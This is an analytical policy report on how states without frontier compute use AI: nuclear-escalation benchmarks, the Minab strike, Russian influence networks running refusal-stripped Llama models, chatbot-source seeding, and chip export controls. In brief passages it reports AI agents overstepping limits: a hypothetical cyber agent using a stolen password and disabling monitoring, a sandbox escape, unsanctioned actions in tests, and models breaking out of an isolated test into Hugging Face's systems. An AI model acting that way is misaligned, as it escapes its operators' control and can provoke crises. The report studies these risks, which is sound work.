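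*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, five of them open-weight, many variants of 151 scenarios involving real countries and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese and open-weight. Actual use stayed below 2 percent for every model. Threats and use together averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use.

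The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and on crisis questions all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 percent of these questions. A staff officer who asked it a question only once would not know that the next answer might be very different.

| Study | Open-weight models | How often they chose nuclear options |
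|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat | Use: 0.14–0.20% of actions |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | Use: about 0.25% of actions, before the changes |
| Touchent | DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 | Use: 83–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM, Llama, Qwen | Threat or use: 8–23% of answers |

The rates differ by a factor of several hundred, probably mostly because the tests have different rules, so they are a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis. Most of these studies also have no human players for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did, and its human players, like the models, chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A real headquarters has allies to consult, officers who disagree, and the option of waiting for more information. Most of the games also give the model an accurate account of events,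 so they don't test whether it would mistake an exercise for an attack.

The studies show that a ministry cannot rely on one test to establish that a model is cautious. The most and least escalatory models in the benchmark were both open-weight, so open weights alone do not determine how escalatory a model is.

### Do people stop the error?

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because the system was new and he did not trust it. People find it harder to doubt a system that is usually right. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed problems that the aid did not report and followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, whose crews had learned to trust the software, shot down two friendly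 aircraft and killed three people.

A little knowledge of AI can make overreliance on it worse. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, and those who knew a little trusted it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, but an officer who has taken a short training course may well be among those who know a little.

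The best-known case from a state without frontier compute is Israel's. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is accurate, a human approved every strike, but such short checks could have caught few of the mistakes.

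AI advice can also influence leaders well before a crisis. The Irregular Warfare Center suggests that planners who see an AI favour a pre-emptive strike in six of ten wargames will let that number influence their real assessments. This is conjecture, but the instability that Jensen and colleagues measured makes it more worrying, because another ten runs might give a different number. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm leaders with information, leaving them less able to question any single item.

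### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates the article's evidence, which comes from a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. They said flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed.

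The AI system was Maven, made by the American company Palantir, which helps analysts find targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, Newsweek reported. Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If the data wrongly listed the school as a military site, software working as designed would still have proposed it as a target, and the failure would lie with the people who didn't check.

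Minab shows that a rich military with long experience can make this kind of error, so the cause is not a lack of frontier compute. Many other states have fewer analysts and older images, which would make such errors more likely. But few of them could strike 2,000 targets in four days, so their analysts might have more time for each one. The case provides no evidence about open-weight models, since Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's closed model Claude at the time. It is also weak evidence about escalation, because the war had already begun and Iran has no nuclear weapons.

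### Agents on networks that no developer can see

An AI agent can cause harm through its own actions, even if no one takes its advice. Suppose a cyber unit orders an agent to map a rival's military network without disturbing it. The agent finds its way blocked, uses a stolen password, and switches off a monitoring program that is slowing it down. The rival sees part of its air-defence network fail during a crisis and cannot tell whether an agent has overreached or an attack has begun, and the unit that sent the agent may not know what happened either.

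AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by models, and Kimi K3 escaped from its sandbox. Both happened in monitored tests, and no such case on a military network is publicly known. If a downloaded model acted this way on a military network, only the state using it could notice, and many states have nobody assigned to look for it. Even a closed model can be hard for its developer to track inside a military system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web.

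Lasting loss of control would require much more than an accidental provocation. An agent would have to keep itself running against the state's wishes, and a state with few chips has few machines that could run a hidden copy of a large model. Agents built for cyberattacks are less limited by this, because they are designed to operate on other people's networks. For now, it is more plausible that an agent would provoke a rival by accident than that it would escape permanently.

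### Pressure on the United States and China

Military use of AI by these states could also push the two leading powers to field AI faster and test it less. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* asserts that a race to put AI into military command is accelerating, but does not say how much of it smaller states cause. American policy on drones offers some evidence. When the Pentagon loosened its rules for buying drones in July 2025, its memo cited the casualties that drones cause in Ukraine and the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries make each year. But the Pentagon had announced its Replicator programme in 2023 in response to the size of China's forces, so rivalry with China would have been a strong motive even without the war in Ukraine.

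This pressure probably has little effect on the training of frontier models, which companies would race to build anyway. It has more effect on how quickly militaries adopt AI. If Russia's example led the Pentagon to skip months of testing, the added risk could be larger than the direct risk from the Russian drones, because American forces are much larger. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

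### Why AI might reduce the danger

AI could also make false alarms less likely. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that it could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. An AI check would help most if it failed for different reasons than the existing checks, so one that relied on the same radars would add little. Any such check would also need careful testing against events that have almost never happened.

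The claim that AI makes strikes more precise has less support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have caused the increase.

Nuclear doctrine is a stronger reason for calm. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel. However, SIPRI finds no agreement on what human control means, and a leader who approves a model's plan after a short briefing would satisfy most definitions. SIPRI's Lora Saalman thinks AI is unlikely to trigger nuclear use, and she points to regional tensions and misread signals as other possible causes. That fits what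 happened in 2025, when a terrorist attack started the fighting between India and Pakistan and AI was one of many tools used.

The United States and China also have the largest military AI programmes. Maven, an American military AI system, alone supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). No state without frontier compute is known to use AI on that scale. If the danger grows with the amount of use, most of it comes from the United States and China. The amount of use matters less between India and Pakistan, where one badly timed mistake could start a catastrophe.

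## How do states use open-weight models in influence operations?

An influence operation is a covert attempt, usually by a state, to change what people believe or how they vote. Russia runs the best-documented operation that uses its own copy of an open-weight model. Language models have made influence operations much cheaper, but there is little evidence that they have made propaganda more convincing or more widely read.

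### Why operators host their own models

The people behind the Russian operation first used a closed model. In September 2023 DC Weekly, a fake American news site, stopped copying other outlets' articles word for word and began rewriting them with AI. One article still carried a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). The site's reported owner was John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia, who denied that his newer sites belonged to a Russian influence operation, according to the security company Recorded Future (2024).

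Recorded Future calls Dougan's later network CopyCop. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by 2025 the network was probably running "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, modified to remove refusals, on its own servers. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the servers. There is good evidence that CopyCop hosts its own model. Dougan showed French television a script that calls the local-hosting program Ollama, and text left in one article gave a knowledge cutoff close to Llama 3 8B's. The exact version is a guess based on which uncensored copies are most popular.

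An operator that hosts its own model has no account that a developer can ban, leaves no logs with a foreign company and meets no refusals. Refusals probably mattered least to CopyCop. Notes left in DC Weekly's articles show that the closed model complied when CopyCop's operators asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and American politicians. Dougan also wanted a model with a different slant. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he complained of Western bias in existing models and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune on.

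The hardware is cheap. If a gaming graphics card runs the model at 50 tokens a second, it can generate a 1,000-token article in 20 seconds and 19,000 of them in under five days. CopyCop published slightly more than that per month in its early phase, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Quality can suffer, however, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. In one case CopyCop published the model's request for more context instead of an article.

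### One story, from source text to search results

A false story from June 2025 shows how the parts of the network fit together. Recorded Future traced it through most of these steps.

1. **Source text.** After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields on June 1, the network invented a story that leaked NATO intelligence reports showed Russia planning huge retaliatory strikes on Kyiv, Lviv and other cities.
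2. **Rewriting.** A language model turned the text into a news article. Leftovers elsewhere on CopyCop's sites show that its operators ask for answers in JSON, a format that publishing software can read. Nobody seems to have checked this article, because it ended with the model's note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".
3. **Fake site.** The story appeared on Silver City News and WVAL News, two of 35 American-themed sites that the network had registered on a single day in January. Such sites mostly publish rewritten real news, which makes them look like working local papers. Only six of the 35 had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media.
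4. **Distribution.** The Slovenian branch of InfoDefense, another Russian network, repeated the story. A site belonging to a third network, Portal Kombat, then picked it up.
5. **Search results.** Anyone who searches for the claim can now find it on several sites that look independent of one another. There are no public figures for how many people read the story, and no evidence that a chatbot repeated it.

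### From invented newspapers to stolen brands

CopyCop set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025, some of them in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The operation mostly published on invented local news sites until mid-2025, but has repeatedly impersonated real outlets since July of that year, according to *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, by Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. They call the operation Storm-1516. Recorded Future treats that as another name for CopyCop, while NewsGuard uses it for a wider operation that includes Dougan's work.

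In February 2026, a copy of the French site FranceSoir published forged emails linking President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, under the name of a real reporter, Victor Cousin. The operators had already published 91 fake articles in Cousin's name to make the byline credible. The claim spread in 38,000 posts on X, which drew 20.4 million views, or about 540 per post. Huet and colleagues counted 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, with 274 million views on X. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) counts at least 906 fake reports that Russian campaigns published under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 was spreading false claims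 about three Democratic Senate candidates just before the American midterm elections in November 2026.

Llama contributed little to those views. France's agency against foreign online interference, VIGINUM, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations and found that they generally spread deepfakes, which a text model cannot make. In June 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that humans probably wrote the network's targeted stories and that its new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media. The language model mainly supplies the ordinary-looking articles around the false story. The model the network used in 2026 isn't publicly known.

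### Seeding chatbots' sources

Propagandists struggle to find readers, and chatbots could solve this problem because they already have an audience. If a developer includes propaganda sites in a model's training data, the sites' claims can enter the weights months after they are published. A chatbot that searches the web, whether its model is open or closed, can also summarise a propaganda page soon after it goes up.

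Russian operators are trying to change chatbots' answers with edited articles. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions. A planning document for Germany reports 200,000 finished web pages and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. A proposal for Armenia describes a clone of Wikipedia with invented crimes on a leading politician's page. The reporters confirmed that 42 of the operation's websites existed. But a contractor has reason to exaggerate its results to its client, and the targets don't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

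Tests of how often chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin claims give very different results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent of its 128. GDI chose subjects that mainstream outlets hardly cover. It also has an interest in the result, because it compiles lists of disinformation sites and suggests such a list as a remedy. In a 2025 study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in only 5 percent of answers.

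The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot has better pages to draw on when a subject is well covered. Seeding should therefore work best in languages with few speakers and on local politics, which makes it a bigger problem for Armenia than for France. But fewer people ask about such subjects, so seeding also has limited reach.

### Why most known cases involve closed models

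The developer of a closed model can read its logs, so it can find operations that outsiders would miss. The Diplomat (2025) reports that Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash, in a campaign OpenAI named "Sneer Review". In August 2024 OpenAI banned the accounts of an Iranian operation, Storm-2035, which had written articles and comments about the American election. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were behind about three quarters of the use of Gemini for influence operations that it had found. That April, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas.

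No good public evidence shows Iran using a named open-weight model in an influence operation. Iran may prefer closed models, or the evidence may be missing only because the developers of closed models are the ones looking for these operations. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) notes that OpenAI also found Russian-linked operators using DeepSeek. OpenAI cannot read DeepSeek's logs, so it presumably learned this from operators who also used ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the operators hosted DeepSeek's weights themselves.

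| Operation | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly (Russia) | GPT-3, closed | Text left in articles |
| CopyCop (Russia) | Llama 3, self-hosted | Text left in articles, operator's interview, press reports |
| Sneer Review (China) | ChatGPT, closed | Developer's investigation |
| Storm-2035 (Iran) | ChatGPT, closed | Developer's investigation |

Counts of known cases understate how much operators use open-weight models, because the self-hosting operators who become known are the careless or boastful ones. An operator who uses a newer model and checks its output would leave far fewer traces. Outsiders are also less likely to detect these operations now, because CISA, the FBI and the State Department have cut the offices that shared information about foreign operations with companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

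### Does AI make propaganda more persuasive?

Wack and colleagues studied a real influence operation before and after its site, DC Weekly, switched to AI. They collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets increased agreement with the article's main claim, and the difference between them was not significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also not significant.

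AI thus saved labour without an obvious loss of quality, although other changes at the site at the same time could have affected the result. The earlier articles were copied from professional outlets such as RT, so their quality was harder to match than that of a typical troll's writing. But the site used a closed model, and nobody has run the same comparison on CopyCop's Llama articles.

A conversation can persuade more than an article. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the study measured persuasion as the difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

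| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A reward model, on two open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, same models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model matters most for states with few chips. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model predicted which would change the participant's mind most, and the participant saw only that one. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the study's estimate of how persuasion increases with compute, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 405-billion one, which took about 50 times as much compute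 to train, would add about 2.7 points. A state could therefore get a similar gain by using a small model and good training data.

The data are harder to obtain. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after. A state could pay survey participants to produce such conversations, but for foreign audiences it would have to do so discreetly. The reward model was also a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An operator who wanted to avoid closed models would need to build the reward model from an open one, which the study did not test.

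The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of the factual claims made using it were inaccurate. The falsehoods may not have helped, because telling a model to invent information did not significantly increase persuasion. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

### The sceptics' case: reach is the bottleneck

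In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency needed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A few servers can now produce more text than that. But the agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without language models, and it isn't clear that this achieved much. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the agency's accounts there, and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

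Reach limits the effect of conversations even more. If 1 percent of a country's voters talked with a model that shifted them by 9 points, average opinion would move by 0.09 points, and less than 0.04 points of that shift would remain a month later. Participants in the *Science* study were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

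Operators seem to consider audiences scarce, because they pay for them. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes how the Storm-1516 network used marketing accounts and probably paid influencers before Hungary's election in April 2026. It also identifies 36 TikTok accounts that purported to be legitimate marketing efforts and had each built up 10,000 to 80,000 followers. Since January 2026 these accounts have shifted from commercial content to political posts that match Russian narratives, according to Defense One (2026).

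Hungary is also the best recent field test, though mainly of a government's use of AI on its own voters. Experts attributed at least 90 percent of the disinformation to domestic sources, the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports. The ruling party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content extensively, according to *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues. Political Capital found that Fidesz published two to three times as much as its rival Tisza on some platforms but got less engagement. It also found that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent to 29 percent despite Fidesz's warnings. Tisza won a two-thirds majority. The result shows that volume alone could not win the election, but it doesn't prove that the AI content had no effect, because Fidesz might have lost by more without it.

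The sceptics' case is strong for articles on fake websites but weaker for agents that hold thousands of conversations through established accounts, because these agents could build an audience as well as write for it. Open-weight models are now good enough for states to try this, but no published study has measured how well it works.

### Could influence operations cause a catastrophe?

Propaganda has contributed to mass killing. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that broadcasts by the radio station RTLM accounted for about 10 percent of participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. But RTLM was a popular domestic station with support inside the government, and armed people were ready to act on its broadcasts. A foreign state's fake newspaper has none of these advantages. The more immediate danger is that a government will use a downloaded model to produce propaganda against a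 minority in its own country, where it already controls the main media channels.

Influence operations can also do damage through elections. Romania annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after fears of Russian interference, but the case centred on TikTok promotion, and no open-weight model is known to have played a part. An operation that swung a close vote could end foreign support for a country such as Ukraine, or weaken an alliance that deters war. Several more events would have to follow before this led to mass death, and each depends on much besides propaganda.

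A false report during a nuclear crisis could lead to catastrophe more directly, because it only has to convince a few officials for a few hours. In December 2016, one website published a fabricated story, written without a language model, about an Israeli nuclear threat. That was enough to make Pakistan's defence minister remind Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and nothing more happened.

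A propaganda network could use a model like CopyCop's to make a false report look confirmed by publishing it on dozens of sites in several languages within minutes. The invented NATO intelligence of June 2025 shows that CopyCop is willing to fake warnings of attack, though there is no sign that any government acted on them. Leaders can check such claims using satellites, radars and direct lines to other governments. A fake is most dangerous when those sources are slow or ambiguous and an angry public is already demanding a response, as could happen between India and Pakistan. Even then, the propaganda would be worsening an existing crisis rather than starting one.

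## Do sanctions and export controls keep advanced AI from these states?

Sanctions and export controls have probably helped keep Russia, Iran and North Korea from training frontier models. They have not kept American chips out of Russian drones, and they can't stop anyone from downloading published weights. Controls work best on things a state needs in large numbers and cannot copy. A drone needs one pocket-sized computer, while a frontier training run needs many thousands of large chips wired together.

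### Drone components

CSIS traced 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones and other unmanned systems to their makers. American companies made more than half of them, including about 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent.

These shares are based on where each maker has its head office. An American processor may come from a factory in Taiwan and reach Russia through a dealer in Hong Kong, so the figures don't show who sold the parts to Russia. They also understate how much Russian drones depend on China, because they cover only AI-related electronics, not parts such as motors and batteries.

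Most of the parts are ordinary commercial goods, which makes the trade hard to stop. A manufacturer sells them in bulk to a distributor, which sells to smaller dealers in many countries. A trading company in a country that has not joined the sanctions buys from one of these dealers and ships the parts to Russia. The manufacturer usually knows only the first buyer. A Kyiv School of Economics study of 2023 trade records found that Western companies had designed many of the goods, but most of Russia's imports of them came through China and Hong Kong, with smaller amounts through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

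Iran has its own network of brokers, which it also uses to help Russia. McAuliffe, a former CIA official, describes in *Russia's drone pipeline* how the Iranian company Sahara Thunder used shipping firms in the Emirates and India to sell Russia drones and components, and to negotiate the deal for a drone factory in Russia. After the US Treasury sanctioned Sahara Thunder, Iran set up new companies. McAuliffe thinks Iran is almost certainly still helping Russia because foreign parts keep turning up in the wreckage, though this doesn't establish who arranged the supply.

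Sanctions make the parts more expensive. The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for the same goods sold elsewhere. With that increase, a $300 computing module would cost Russia about $560. This adds little to the cost of a $50,000 Lancet, but $560 is more than Russia paid for an entire Molniya drone in its first version. Sanctions therefore slow the spread of autonomy most among the cheapest drones, which Russia uses in the largest numbers.

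### Chips for training

Most known smuggling of large AI chips serves China. A June 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,000 chips. The network's members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

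The largest documented shipment to a sanctioned state went to Russia through India. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported from trade data that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight H100s or similar chips, so the shipment may have contained nearly 8,900 chips. The price, about $270,000 per server, suggests the servers were fully equipped.

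That would be a lot of computing power for Russia. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier for each chip, 8,888 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about eleven months if one developer got all of them and could wire them together. There is no public sign that this happened, and no Russian developer is known to have trained a model near that size. But the case shows that Russia's shortage of chips is not absolute, and that official targets for domestic computing may not include everything it has.

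The shipment to Russia is about 6 percent of the median estimate for China, though the Russian figure comes from five months of trade records and the Chinese figure is an estimate for a full year. No comparable shipment to Iran or North Korea is publicly known. Both have bought foreign electronics illegally for decades, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that they have no advanced chips. Either could get the hardware to run a model much more easily than the hardware to train one, since Kimi K3 needs three servers to run, which would fit in a van.

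### Rented computing

Companies that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them. For years, American rules restricted where these chips could go and who could own them, but left a large gap for customers who used them over the internet. Chinese companies used this gap to rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

The US Commerce Department narrowed this gap with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered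 in one of these places, and sellers must check for indirect ownership. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world but exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

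989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With 760 H100s, a developer would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule is a serious obstacle to renting enough compute for frontier training. But those chips could match the training compute of South Korea's A.X K1 in about eleven weeks. They could also run about 30 copies of Kimi K3 at once, with each copy stored at 4 bits per parameter. A hacking service would find that useful, and the new rule would not require a licence for it.

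Other American sanctions already stop American companies from doing nearly any business with Iran or North Korea. For these two states, the new rule matters mainly where a foreign company runs the data centre. The rule also depends on the operator knowing who the customer is. A Russian agency that rents through a Dubai company owned on paper by a local citizen may well pass the check. Data centres that already serve the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to tell how well the rule works.

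The rule also makes chips harder to get for states not under sanctions. Because of the risk of resale, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. A Brazilian university may have to wait for a licence that an American cloud company in São Paulo doesn't need. This gives governments in these countries another reason to use small or downloaded models, and leaves them more dependent on American companies for anything larger.

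### Stealing a closed model

A state could also steal the weights of a closed model. The weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without removing anything the owner would miss. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to obtain them, from bribing an employee to attacking the supplier of the company's software. It concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take years of work.

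Size gives the owner some protection. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes, at 4 bits per parameter, can serve as a rough guide:

1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits / 10^8 bits per second = 112,000 seconds

Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need 31 hours. If the company limited suspicious outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about 130 days, giving the company much more time to notice. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, but its security standard at the time explicitly did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

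Russia is the sanctioned state best equipped to steal model weights. In early 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email and later some of its source code. AI may also make break-ins easier. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a supposedly isolated test, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. The models were not trying to steal weights, but a spy service could direct a similar system to do so.

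There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. One reason may be that states currently gain little from theft. Stealing a released closed model would put a state about three months ahead of where it would be if it downloaded the best open-weight model, and would risk losing a valuable spy or a secret way into an American network. An unreleased model would be worth more. Theft would also become more attractive if developers stopped publishing the weights of strong models, so restricting open models would require better security around closed ones.

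### The American order of June 2026

Besides controlling the chips that states need to build advanced AI, governments can control access to finished models. The United States tried this in June 2026 with an order on foreign access that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic had released them on Tuesday, June 9, and the order came by the end of that week. The company called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Access returned around July 1, after less than three weeks.

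The department never explained the order publicly. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the order followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company still did not know the reason for the order when the controls ended. If weak safeguards were the reason, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same weakness.

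The order did little to sanctioned states. Anthropic already barred them, and those who got in with false identities, as Midnight Blizzard's operators apparently had, would not have announced their nationality. The companies and governments that lost access were mostly in friendly countries. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write from Britain, conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without regard to alliances. They don't think the answer is for every ally to train its own frontier model, which nearly all of them cannot afford. They recommend several cheaper measures instead:

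- agreements with the producing states that guarantee access;
- domestic servers for running models;
- open-weight models as a reserve;
- computing and staff shared between neighbouring states;
- better basic security, since most successful break-ins still exploit old weaknesses such as unpatched software.

The last item, installing updates, depends least on anyone else. A ministry that loses Mythos 5 for three weeks loses a good tool for finding flaws in its software, but a ministry that doesn't install updates would be vulnerable with or without it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the open-weight reserve is also politically exposed, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. If a government switches from Claude to Kimi, China rather than the United States can cut off its supply of future models.

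The United States has no standing export category for model weights. A January 2025 rule created one for the largest closed models but exempted advanced open ones (Caixin Global, 2025). The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category. A future cut-off may therefore again be an order to one company, which allies can hardly plan for.

### China's draft export controls

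On October 16, 2026, four months after the American order, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the 23 include core technologies of large language models, AI chip design, malicious code generation and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The commerce ministry says companies could still export most AI technology freely.

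For the listed technologies, the treatment depends on how a Chinese company takes its model abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through an interface, website or app | Not covered |
| Puts a small version on a user's device | Not covered |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Licence, which may be automatic |
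| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |
| Exports technology already published openly | Not covered |

Suppose a Kenyan ministry wants to use a restricted Chinese model. It could do so over the internet without a Chinese licence, but its requests would go to the company's servers. The company would need permission to install the model in Nairobi, where the ministry would control the data. The draft therefore makes more independent use harder but doesn't restrict online access, which the company can monitor or switch off. This would most affect AI sovereignty projects that relied on a Chinese contractor. A ministry with its own engineers could still download published weights.

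According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban some exports altogether, including the core technology of models trained on China's most sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Russia could not legally buy the Chinese army's own agents under such a ban, but its military would lose little of what it is known to use, because Russian developers start from ordinary open models.

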